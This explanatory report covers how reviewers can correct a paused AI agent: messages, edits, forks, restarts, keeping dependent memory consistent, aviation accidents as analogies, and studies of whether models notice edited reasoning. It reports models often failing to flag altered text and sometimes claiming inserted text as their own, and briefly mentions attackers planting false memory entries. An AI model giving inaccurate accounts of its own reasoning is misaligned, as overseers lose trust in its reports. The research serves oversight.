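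Extra time helps less with mistakes of understanding. Sarter and Woods told their pilots not to hurry and asked most of their questions when the pilots had little else to do, but gaps in understanding still appeared. A reviewer who does not know that the model receives a summary could study the original messages for hours without finding the problem. Time helps most if the reviewer knows what to look for or has a list of settings to check.

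Pilots are better trained than agent reviewers, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. In a 2011 Boeing survey cited by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, 61% of pilots said they had repeatedly had difficulty with flight management tasks during their first six months on an aircraft type, and only 25% felt that their training had prepared them adequately. Many agent reviewers have no training at all, so they may make more of the simple mistakes that experience seems to reduce, such as changing a plan without making it the active one.

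The most fundamental difference is that a language model is less predictable than an autothrottle. An autothrottle follows the same rule on every takeoff, so its manual can give the speed at which its behavior changes. A language model's next action depends on all the text it receives and can vary even when that text is the same, so no manual can list everything it might do after an edit. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that earlier research on supervising automation studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, not ordinary users who hand over open-ended tasks in everyday language.

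Everyday language could also make agents easier to supervise. A pilot who enters a target and expects the aircraft to follow it is treating the computer too much like a colleague, but a language model that reads "the budget is now 4,500 euros" may well adjust its plan without further instructions. This works only if the new figure reaches the model. The reviewer can also ask the agent what it intends to do, which pilots could not do with a 1990s flight computer. However, Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment with locked files showed that a model's answer about a fact can change while its action stays the same.

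The comparison therefore works best for the software around the model. Permission levels, saved plans and the point where a run resumes follow fixed rules, much like cockpit modes, and a reviewer can look up most of these rules. But the rules may change with a new release. Sarter and Woods received 54 reports of trouble entering data, largely because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight software, so an entry that worked on one aircraft could fail on another.

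Cockpit research gives good reason to expect that reviewers will misjudge what happens next, but it can't be used to predict how a model will interpret a particular edit. The closest equivalent to a cockpit's mode display is the agent's next proposed action, provided the software shows it to the reviewer before carrying it out. If the booking agent proposes a 950-euro ticket when only 775 euros are available, the reviewer knows the old limit is still in use somewhere.

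## Choosing between an edit, a message and a restart

When the booking agent proposes the 950-euro ticket, a reviewer can add an instruction, edit the state in place, fork the run from an earlier checkpoint or start again. These corrections differ in the input the model receives next and in how much of the agent's work is kept.

### Four ways to correct the same mistake

The simplest correction is a new message: "The budget is now 4,500 euros. Spend at most 775 on each remaining ticket." The model reads the earlier conversation with this message at the end. The agent keeps its work, and anyone who checks the run later can see what the reviewer changed and when. However, the old budget and the note about 1,150 euros a ticket are still there, and the model must infer that the message overrides them. A message suits new information and changes of mind, where the earlier text was right at the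 time. On recent Claude models, it also avoids the loss of reasoning that editing an earlier message can cause.

An edit in place removes the conflict if the reviewer finds every copy of the old figure. The model then reads 4,500 as though it had always been the budget. The agent keeps its other work, but the conversation no longer shows that anyone changed the budget. Evidence of the change survives only in an older checkpoint or a separate log. An edit suits a single wrong value that few other entries depend on, such as a misspelled passenger name on a ticket the agent has not yet booked.

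A fork takes the agent back to a checkpoint before the mistake, such as the one before the agent wrote the 1,150-euro note. The reviewer changes the budget there, and the model reads the conversation up to that point and works out a new limit. The old run is kept for comparison, but the new run loses everything the agent did after the checkpoint, including any fares it found. A fork works well when an error has affected many later entries and the reviewer can tell where it began. If the agent has bought tickets since the checkpoint, the reviewer has to record them in the new run.

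A restart gives the model only a new set of instructions. The reviewer can keep the old run on file, but the agent loses all its searches and decisions. A restart suits a task the agent misunderstood from the beginning, or a conversation so confused that nobody can find the error. The new instructions must include the two tickets the agent has already bought, or it may buy six more.

### When to abandon the history

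The main evidence for restarting comes from experiments in which language models received a task either in one complete instruction or piece by piece over several messages. Scores averaged 39% lower when the task came in pieces, according to a summary in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025). *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) therefore advises users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in a single instruction. A reviewer who has already sent an agent three corrections is in a similar position, although the experiments tested 2025 models on their own, not agents halfway through a task.

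In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in multi-turn performance instead to a gap between what users mean and what models understand. They considerably reduced the drop with a method based on that view. If they are right, a clearer message could sometimes replace a restart.

A restart also discards whatever the agent got right, and the new run can repeat the mistake. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) tested Loci, a system that tries to remove only the faulty part. Loci works with an assistant that turns each of the user's answers into a constraint. If the user says "not before 6 p.m.", the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", and the user then rejects the flight it proposes, Loci has to work out which constraint caused the bad proposal.

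If exactly one constraint is wrong, and all constraints and all remaining flights start out equally plausible, Loci counts the flights that break each constraint and no other. If six flights break only the departure time, three break only a rule about direct flights and one breaks only the price limit, the probability that the departure time is the wrong constraint is 6/(6 + 3 + 1), or 60%. When several constraints may be wrong, Loci gives each flight a probability of being the one the user wants, and scores each constraint by the total probability of the flights it rules out.

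Loci deletes a constraint with a high score, asks the user about one with a middling score and leaves the rest alone. After a first failure, it needed 46–79% fewer additional exchanges on average than the strongest alternative in the study. Locating the error was still difficult. In a controlled test with the highest error rate, Loci ranked a wrong constraint first in 74.4% of failed conversations and a correct one first in the rest. A human reviewer might do better or worse than Loci's automatic repairs, but would face the same trade-off. Deleting an entry without checking it saves time but may remove a correct one.

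*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) includes a small study of people using forks with actual agents. It presents AGDebugger, a tool that saves each agent's state before every message. When a person edits an old message, AGDebugger returns the agents to that point and starts a new session, while keeping the old one. The return is only approximate. The tool can't unsend an email, and for an agent that browses the web, it restores the page address and scroll position but not the state of the website's server.

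Eight people experienced with language models each had 30 minutes to steer a failing team of agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. Only two people succeeded, and both had edited messages near the start of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading it.

Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits had less effect because the model could still draw on the unedited messages before them. Two successes are weak evidence that going back to where the problem began works better than correcting the latest message. Participants also rated resetting to an earlier message as more helpful than sending a new one (4.9 versus 4.1 out of 5).

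### What happened when people edited an agent's plan

People can also make an agent worse by editing it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific as they worked with an agent on six everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulated environment. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed.

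The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups could edit each plan before the agent began, while the other two had to use the plan as it stood. In one group of each pair, the agent then carried out the plan automatically. In the other, participants checked every action and could approve it, give written feedback or specify a different action.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. The table below shows two scores after editing, the first for the group with automatic execution and the second for the group with user-checked execution. Accuracy is the share of runs that ended with the correct result, shown first without plan editing and then with it.

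| Task | Original plan score | Scores after editing | Accuracy, automatic execution | Accuracy, user-checked execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.00 → 0.13 |
| 2. Credit card repayment (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| 3. Television repair (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 0.44 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.52 |
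| 4. Weekday alarms (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 0.95 → 0.75 | 0.89 → 0.82 |
| 5. Return flights (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 0.98 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| 6. Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.56 |

All three correct plans got worse when people could edit them, and so did the flawed plan for the television repair. Only the currency plan improved. The original version put both exchanges in one step, so the agent made the first and skipped the second. Splitting the step in two fixed this, but most participants didn't do it. Nobody could change the plan once execution had begun, so anyone who noticed the missing exchange later could not fix it.

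Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Deleting a step also deleted everything listed under it, and some participants asked for an undo button, so clumsy editing tools may explain part of the damage.

Even with a top-scoring plan, the agent got the wrong result about a third of the time, mostly because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary. Accuracy rose from 0.06 to 0.23 when people could check the agent's actions, even without being able to edit the plan. Across all tasks, people checking the execution specified an action themselves 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times.

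The extra control also made the work harder, and people involved in both planning and execution reported a higher workload on a standard questionnaire. Involvement in planning significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while involvement in execution affected effort and people's sense of how well they had done.

Editing also did not help people judge which plans to trust, although those who could edit plans reported less confidence in them. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted one with a lower score. About half of the answers were calibrated in every group. On the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% were, so most people trusted a flawed plan whether or not they could edit it. Calibration of trust in the execution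 was also about the same in every group, at 64% to 66%.

### How many plans must be flawed for editing to pay

The results for tasks 1 and 4 allow a rough break-even estimate. With automatic execution, the chance to edit raised accuracy by 0.10 on the flawed currency plan and lowered it by 0.20 on the correct alarm plan. If a share *p* of an agent's plans are flawed, editing pays when

0.10 × *p* > 0.20 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

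At these values, letting people edit every plan would raise average accuracy only if more than two-thirds of the plans were flawed. If half were flawed, it would lower average accuracy by 0.05.

This estimate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Under automatic execution, Task 1 was the only flawed task on which editing was associated with higher accuracy. Averaged over all three flawed tasks, editing was associated with a drop of about 0.03, so by those figures it would never be worthwhile. The results were much more favorable in the groups that also checked each action. Editing was associated with an average gain of about 0.09 on flawed plans and an average loss of 0.03 on correct ones, so it would break even if about a quarter of plans were flawed. Most of the differences on individual tasks are small enough to be due to chance. Even the drop on the alarm task may be partly due to chance,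 because the two groups that edited plans used the same tools but had average scores of 4.3 and 4.8.

The participants were crowd workers doing invented errands, and people spending their own money might read a plan more carefully. GPT-3.5-turbo is also far weaker than the models in current agents. A stronger agent would probably write fewer flawed plans, so editors would have fewer chances to help and more chances to do harm.

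The most important difference is that the reviewer of a paused agent often has a reason to intervene, whereas participants in the experiment looked at every plan before anything had gone wrong. A reviewer who has just seen the agent propose a 950-euro ticket knows something is wrong, so the relevant *p* is much higher. The experiment is therefore a better argument against routinely rewriting plans than against correcting a known error.

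### Direct edits compared with written feedback

Two studies from 2026 give some support for editing over sending a message. One of them, *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested language models on exam questions that needed several steps of reasoning. It corrected wrong steps either with a follow-up message or by editing the model's written reasoning. GPT-4o got the step right after 78.9% of edits and 67.4% of messages. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 gained 11 and 13 percentage points from editing, but a small open model gained less than two.

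These models answered single questions, and a program simulated most of the human corrections. Before the edited reasoning went back to the model, software highlighted the change, removed most of the text after it and masked numbers, and another model condensed the result into a new prompt. When Zhou and colleagues left out the text processing, the correction rate fell by 23%, so this processing probably accounted for much of the advantage. Because the model redid everything after the corrected step, the method resembles a fork more than an edit in place.

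In the other study, *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at a research lab to repair plans for teams of agents. With the basic version of the tool, participants rated direct edits as matching their intentions better than written feedback (6.4 versus 5.6 out of 7). They also found editing somewhat harder work. Participants tended to combine the two, using feedback for broad changes and edits for details. None chose manual editing as their favorite method, but some compared feedback on a whole plan to "rolling a dice".

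Written requests can have unexpected results. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people used everyday language to request changes to a robot's plan. They found 4 of 24 revisions only partly satisfying, because the model left out something they wanted or added something they had not requested. Everyone eventually got a workable plan, after an average of 2.4 rounds.

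The size of the change matters too. He, Kim and colleagues also gave a language model broken plans for math problems, with written instructions for fixing them. The model either rewrote the whole plan or listed small edits for software to apply. Rewritten plans led to the right answer 84% of the time. Edited plans did so 55% of the time, excluding cases where the software could not apply the edits. When the plan needed an extra step, the success rate was 86% for rewrites and 27% for edits. Edits did slightly better when only the description of a step had to change, at 91% to 86%. The model made these edits itself, so the percentages do not apply to human reviewers, but people can also lose track of how the parts of a plan fit together.

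Editing has another disadvantage when the reviewer is mistaken. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong edit and justify it. A message presents the correction as a claim that the agent can check. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes an agent that treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until its own observations confirm or contradict it. If a reviewer wrongly tells such an agent that a flight has sold out, the agent could look up the flight before ruling it out. If the reviewer instead edits a search result to show the flight as sold out, the agent would have no obvious reason to check.

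### Which correction to use

None of these studies compared all four corrections on the same paused agent. The following choices are therefore a judgment based on partial evidence:

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user's wishes or the facts have changed | Add an instruction | The model may still use the old text |
| One value is wrong, the reviewer is sure of the right one and little depends on it | Edit in place | Other copies of the value remain |
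| An error has spread, and the reviewer knows where it began | Fork from before the error | The new run loses later work and may repeat purchases |
| The agent misunderstood the task, or repeated corrections have failed | Start again with one complete instruction that lists past side effects | The new run loses good work and may repeat the error |
| The reviewer suspects an entry but is not sure | Check it before changing anything | Checking takes time |
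| Nothing suggests that the plan is wrong | Leave the plan alone and check each important action | A hidden flaw may survive |

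## Keeping the rest of the state consistent with an edit

However a reviewer corrects a value, some of the agent's stored text may still depend on the old one. Even a restart doesn't change long-term memory. The best evidence of how this affects agents comes from simulated tasks in 2026, and aircraft accidents show how serious a similar problem can be.

### What one edit leaves behind

The booking agent worked out its limit for each remaining ticket from the budget, the money already spent and the number of tickets still to buy.

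(6,000 − 1,400) ÷ 4 = 1,150

The agent did this calculation only once and saved the answer, so lowering the budget to 4,500 euros does not change the note, and the trip can still end up 1,500 over budget. Other entries can keep the old figures too:

| Entry | Before the edit | After changing only the budget | After correcting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget variable | 6,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
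| Money already spent | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Note in memory | 4,600 left, at most 1,150 each | 4,600 left, at most 1,150 each | 3,100 left, at most 775 each |
| Summary of earlier messages | Six flights for 6,000 | Six flights for 6,000 | Six flights, budget lowered to 4,500 |
| Later plan step | Buy four tickets at up to 1,150 | Buy four tickets at up to 1,150 | Buy four tickets at up to 775 |
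| Instruction to a helper agent | Find fares up to 1,150 | Find fares up to 1,150 | Find fares up to 775 |
| "Usual budget" in long-term memory | 6,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 if the change is permanent, otherwise 6,000 |
| Most the trip can cost | 6,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 |

Searching the state for "6,000" would find the summary and the usual budget, but it would miss the note, the plan step and the helper's instruction, because none of them contains that number.

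The helper needs its new limit before the main agent resumes. Otherwise the helper will keep looking for fares of up to 1,150 euros, and its results may bring the old limit back into the main agent's conversation after the reviewer has removed it.

The 1,400 euros must stay in the state because the agent has spent the money. The reviewer should check this figure against the airline's bookings first, since a repeated purchase would make the new limit of 775 wrong as well. Some edits require action in the outside world to be consistent. If the new budget were 1,200 euros, for example, someone would have to cancel a ticket.

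### Recording the reasons for each entry

Computer scientists were working on this problem long before language models. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief together with the reasons for holding it. When a reason fails, the program withdraws any belief that has no other support, and then any beliefs that depended on that one. *PACMI* (2026) applies the idea to agents' long-term memory. In the booking agent, it would work like this:

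1. The reviewer changes the budget to 4,500 euros.
2. The note about 1,150 euros depends on a budget of 6,000, so the system withdraws it.
3. The plan step and the helper's instruction depend on the note, so the system withdraws them too.
4. The record of the two purchases depends on the airline's confirmations, so it stays.
5. The agent calculates a new limit and rewrites the withdrawn entries.

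Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the assumptions under which it holds. It could keep both a 6,000-euro plan and a 4,500-euro plan, much as a fork preserves the old run.

A related theory, belief revision, concerns what to give up when new information conflicts with existing beliefs. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out its best-known rules in 1985. Their central idea, minimal change, is to accept the new information and give up no more than necessary to make the beliefs consistent again.

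An agent can often make the rest of its state consistent with an edit in more than one way. After the budget cut, the agent cannot buy four more tickets at 1,150 euros each. It could lower the price limit or drop two of the travelers, bringing the total down to 3,700 euros. Both options are logically consistent, so the theory also needs a ranking of which beliefs matter most. A reviewer can supply one by telling the agent that all six people must travel. These rules also assume that the new information is right, so if the reviewer mistypes the budget, a consistent revision will spread the mistake.

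Most agent memories do not record the reasons for their entries. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* that some systems store individual facts and update each one separately, while others link notes on similar topics. Some replace a fact when a newer one contradicts it, but an entry can become wrong without any direct contradiction. *STALE* (2026), which tests agent memory with 400 such scenarios, calls this "implicit conflict". In the booking agent's note, a careful reader might notice that 4,600 euros cannot be left from a budget of 4,500, but the plan step's limit of 1,150 euros a ticket contains no such clue.

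The best time to record a reason is when the agent writes the entry, because the budget and the purchases are then in the model's context. Ordinary memory software saves the entry but discards its connection to the budget and purchases. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, version and reason for each claim, along with any checks the agent has not yet finished.

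Reconstructing the connections later is less reliable. In PACMI's tests, the researchers supplied the connections, and extracting them from text automatically remains future work. *TRACE* (2026) uses one model step to suggest which old entries a new fact might affect and another to check each suggestion. For example, a conversation about trains does not invalidate a travel itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination may invalidate a recommendation for the old one. Because both steps rely on a model's judgment, TRACE cannot guarantee to find every dependency. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgments about dependencies can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions.

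### How agents behave with partly corrected memory

An old conclusion can mislead a model even after someone has corrected the fact behind it. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* with a simulated supply-chain assistant. In each of 50 runs, the assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong. It answered yes-or-no questions and saved its answers for later use. Twenty steps after each wrong fact arrived, a program replaced it with the right one, much as a reviewer might when editing a fact in place.

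On 462 questions asked after a correction, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time if the outdated conclusion was still in memory and 99.6% if the researchers had removed it. When they replaced it with an unrelated sentence of the same length, accuracy was 99.1%, so the errors came from the outdated conclusion rather than the extra text.

Some conclusions stay correct even after a reviewer corrects a fact they depend on. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any trip that has a budget over 5,000 euros or leaves the European Union, and the booking agent has noted that its trip needs approval. If the trip leaves the EU, the note is still correct after a reviewer lowers the budget to 4,500 euros. In the supply-chain test, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair.

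To reduce the work, Chae and colleagues had a language model record only the entries that supported each conclusion, instead of everything that had gone into it. In chains of reasoning up to five steps long, following these records led to as few as half of the dependent conclusions, but to 95–100% of those that were now wrong. Following random records with the same number of links led to only about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

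The model's choices worked because they nearly always included enough reasons to guarantee the conclusion. For the approval note, recording that the trip leaves the EU is enough. If that changes, the agent has to recheck the whole rule, including the cost.

If an agent records a fact only when changing it alone would change the conclusion, it will miss the reasons for any conclusion that has more support than it needs. If the trip costs over 5,000 euros and also leaves the EU, and either fact is enough to justify the note, changing one alone makes no difference, so the agent would record no reason for the note. If the reviewer then cut the budget below 5,000 euros and later switched to a destination inside the EU, the note would be wrong and nothing would mark it for repair.

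The agent can leave out much less when it records how it calculated an amount. Changing any one of the three figures changes the 1,150-euro limit, so the agent should record every input for calculations like this.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested how recorded reasons affect agents' actions. In one of their simulated histories, a software library depends on a component signed with a certain security key. The agent checks the library, the component and the key, finds that they pass and saves the results. Much later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid, and six sessions after that asks the agent to publish the library. The saved result for the library was accurate when the agent wrote it, but the library would now fail the check.

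Agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. The rate was 55% when the failure was one step away and 71% when it was three or more steps away. With Tether, a system that records what each result depends on, the rate fell to 0.3%. Tether marks a saved result as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed or has a newer version, and the agent then checks the result again. Agents using Tether needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

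Showing the model the whole memory helped it sort out the contradictions, but not enough. With the complete store in view, agents with ordinary memory still published 25% of these failing items. Tether's rate rose sharply, to between 9.4% and 22.1%, when users mentioned the dependencies in a different conversation from the checks, because the model could no longer see the reason when it saved the result.

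A simpler remedy is to discard every saved result whenever anything fails. This was as safe as Tether in the experiment, although it took 32% more checks. For a short task such as the six flights, it may be the best choice. The reviewer could delete all the calculated limits and ask the agent to recalculate them from the new budget and the airline's bookings. However, a free-text note may mix calculations with observations, so a reviewer who deletes the whole note could also delete the only record of a purchase.

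*MEME* (2026) compared several memory systems on facts that depend on one another, and none of them solved these tasks with its default settings. Most had stored both the rule and the change, but failed to retrieve the change or to use it in the answer. The largest improvement came from using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, with memory files. The model wrote the updated value into memory as soon as the change arrived. This suggests asking a capable agent to update all its notes before it resumes the task, instead of relying on it to notice conflicts later.

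The agent's own updates can also be incomplete. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a run in which the agent's memory recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next memory had the right room but still had the wrong contents for the pot. A later memory had the wrong room again, although nothing in the environment had changed. Reading a corrected note once is therefore not enough if the agent keeps rewriting it. The researchers selected this run as an illustration, so it does not show how often such errors happen.

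Attackers who can write to an agent's memory may plant false entries. Deleting a planted entry, like correcting an honest mistake, can leave behind conclusions the agent has already drawn from it.

All of these experiments used simulated or prepared tasks, and none had a person edit a paused agent's state. The error rates also depend on how often the researchers made old entries matter.

### Route changes in flight and the Cali accident

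Changing one part of a programmed flight can likewise affect other parts. *A Review and Discussion of Flight Management System Incidents* (Eldredge, Mangold and Dodd, 1992) examined 99 incident reports from 1988 and 1989. The most common result was a missed altitude restriction, because the crew either misunderstood what the automation was doing or could not reprogram it correctly in time.

Changes that controllers requested at short notice caused particular trouble. Eldredge and colleagues partly blamed the design, because the computer did not guide pilots through the necessary steps and feedback was scattered over several displays. Like the incident files in the later PARC/CAST review, these voluntary reports cannot show how often such problems occur.

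Two route entries went wrong on American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, on December 20, 1995. According to the official investigation, Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report when they passed Tulua, a radio beacon north of the airport. When the captain entered a route "direct to" Cali, the computer removed all the points in between, including Tulua. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223* account, Rozo, a beacon near the runway, also disappeared from the displayed route.

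About a minute later, the controller offered a landing from the north, which would save time, and the crew accepted. The new approach began at Tulua, but Tulua was no longer on the displayed route, so the pilots flew past it without realizing.

One of them then tried to set a course for Rozo. The paper chart labeled this beacon "R", so the pilot entered R and selected the first beacon on the list that appeared. That was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá about 130 miles away. The pilot would have had to type Rozo's full name to find it in the computer's database.

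The aircraft turned and flew east for about a minute, still descending. When the crew turned back towards the runway, mountains lay between it and the aircraft. The aircraft struck one at about 8,900 feet, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

Aeronautica Civil attributed the crash to more than the computer. It listed as probable causes that the crew planned and used automation poorly, continued despite many warning signs, lost track of where they were, and failed to go back to basic radio navigation. The airline required pilots to check the coordinates and get each other's approval before changing course through the computer, but the crew did neither. They were also in a hurry, and crashed only about five minutes after accepting the new runway. It was dark, and the controller had no radar. The crew left the speedbrakes extended during the final climb, which slowed the aircraft's ascent.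 The investigators estimated that the aircraft might have cleared the ridge if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes promptly.

The deleted points and the different names on the chart and in the computer contributed to the accident. Boeing had already developed software that kept such points on the display, but this aircraft did not have it. Training had not prevented the accident either. American Airlines had used a similar 1992 crash near Kathmandu to teach well over 95% of its pilots about the danger of continuing to work with a confusing flight computer.

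A reviewer editing an agent's state could make similar mistakes. Deleting a step from a plan may also delete everything listed under it, as in the plan-editing experiment. Labels can also be ambiguous. If two fare searches each produced an "Option B", a reviewer who tells the agent to book Option B may get the wrong flight. Before resuming the agent, the reviewer should compare the whole state before and after the edit and check that each label refers to the intended item.

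### The route change before the Erebus crash

The pilots at Cali entered the changes themselves, but Air New Zealand staff changed the route of a sightseeing flight over Antarctica without telling its pilots. On November 28, 1979, their DC-10 flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board.

The judge Peter Mahon investigated the crash for the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981). For over a year, the airline's computer had placed the southern end of the route about 27 miles west of a radio beacon at McMurdo Station. This took flights down McMurdo Sound, over flat ice and well clear of the mountain. Mahon found that the captain had plotted this route on maps the night before the flight.

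About six hours before departure, staff moved the endpoint to the beacon. The longitude changed from 164°48′ to 166°58′ east, and the route now led straight to Mount Erebus. Nobody told the crew. The flight plan sent to McMurdo gave the name "McMurdo" instead of the coordinates, so the controllers there could not spot the change either.

Airline witnesses testified that they had thought the endpoint was moving only about two miles, but Mahon rejected this. The airline had no written instruction for the change and no written request to inform the captain, and Mahon blamed its loose administrative procedures for making the mistake possible.

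Other conditions also contributed. The crew had descended to about 1,500 feet, although the official minimum was 16,000 feet, or 6,000 feet under certain conditions. Mahon found that the airline and the aviation authority had known about earlier low flights. The pilots were flying in clear air beneath cloud, but the snow and cloud blended into what looked like a flat white surface. This illusion, known as a whiteout, hid the rising slope. Neither pilot had experience flying low over snow.

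Mahon listed ten circumstances without which the crash would not have happened. He concluded that the dominant cause was the airline changing the route without telling the crew, and he cleared the crew of blame. The chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, had found that the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area of poor visibility when the crew were uncertain of their position, as quoted in The Press' *Air N.Z.'s attack may fall on report's reasoning*. Chippindale found no evidence that the coordinate error had misled them, according to erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report*. The Court of Appeal later decided that Mahon had exceeded his terms of reference, as Te Ara's *The Erebus disaster* notes, although many people supported his report.

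If Mahon was right about the captain's maps, they were derived entries outside the computer. They were correct when the captain drew them, but changing the stored route could not update them.

People who work with an agent may also have copies of the old value. A colleague who approves purchases, for example, may still be using the old limit of 1,150 euros a ticket. The reviewer should tell that colleague about the new limit of 775 euros before resuming the agent, and should keep a record of what changed and why. Otherwise, even if the agent's state is consistent, the colleague could approve a ticket that the trip's budget no longer covers.

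## Whether the agent notices and follows an edit

Suppose the reviewer lowers the booking agent's budget to 4,500 euros, corrects every other entry and resumes the run. The agent may adopt the edit and look for tickets at up to 775 euros. It may follow the edit at first, then drift back to its old limit of 1,150. Or it may notice that its history has changed and react, for example by asking who altered the budget or distrusting the rest of its notes.

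A model can notice an edit and still follow it. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which a program, not a human reviewer, altered a language model's text before the model answered a single question. In these studies, "noticing" means only that the model reported an alteration, usually because the researchers asked.

### How often models notice altered text

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models, whose reasoning researchers can freely rewrite: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model. The questions came from a graduate-level science test, a broad academic exam and a mathematics competition. Across their experiments, the researchers used six kinds of change:

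- inserting one irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the reasoning
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing all of it
- replacing it with another model's reasoning on the same question

Half of the chains of thought in the detection tests were altered, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time. Without a warning that the text might have changed, the models did no better than guessing. With a warning, they did modestly better, often by margins small enough to be due to chance. On the science test and the academic exam, most results were no better than chance even when half of the reasoning was missing.

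The researchers also told the models that one step had changed, and in what way, and asked them to find it. On the academic exam, the models located an irrelevant inserted step, which is easy to spot, between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the rate was in the low single digits. In a related detection test, the inserted step concerned the right problem but did not follow from the text before it, and accuracy fell well below chance. A reviewer's edit from 6,000 to 4,500 is even harder for a model to notice.

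The models detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were spotting oddities in the text rather than recognizing their own work. This makes sense because the models have no record of a run beyond the text they receive.

Cywiński and colleagues (2025) had already reported in an informal post that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems. According to Napa and colleagues, the post also found that models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. A budget cut affects decisions, so an agent may notice one more often than a change of wording.

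Neither study covered closed models such as Claude, whose makers do not let outsiders rewrite the models' reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) partly filled this gap in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by using prefill, which is text placed in a model's output for the model to continue as if it had written it. They collected everyday choices, such as indie games over blockbuster games, that a model made consistently across seven wordings of the question. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an earlier reply. For closed models, they put imitation reasoning in the visible answer instead of editing the actual reasoning.

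When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, it recognized between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were. It never flagged untouched text. Its average accuracy across altered and untouched text was therefore at most (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most helpful form of questioning, it recognized 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how the researchers asked.

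Models seldom mention an edit unless asked. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on ordinary conversations in which earlier replies had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when asked directly. Given one original and one replaced reply, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers simply asked the models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent has accepted an edit just because it doesn't mention it.

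### Noticing an edit and following it

Whether a model notices an insertion is a poor predictor of whether it will follow the insertion. The table shows what Claude Opus 4.5 did when the inserted reasoning argued against its usual choice. The figures marked "about" are calculated from its overall rates of noticing and resisting.

| | Followed the inserted text | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Said the text was not its own | 11% | about 24% |
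| Said the text was its own | about 40% | 25% |

In a quarter of cases, the model moved away from the inserted view but claimed the inserted text as its own. When the insertion was in the opening of its answer, it was more common for the model to disown the text but follow it, which happened in 28% of cases. Across all models and types of insertion, the correlation between noticing and resisting was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

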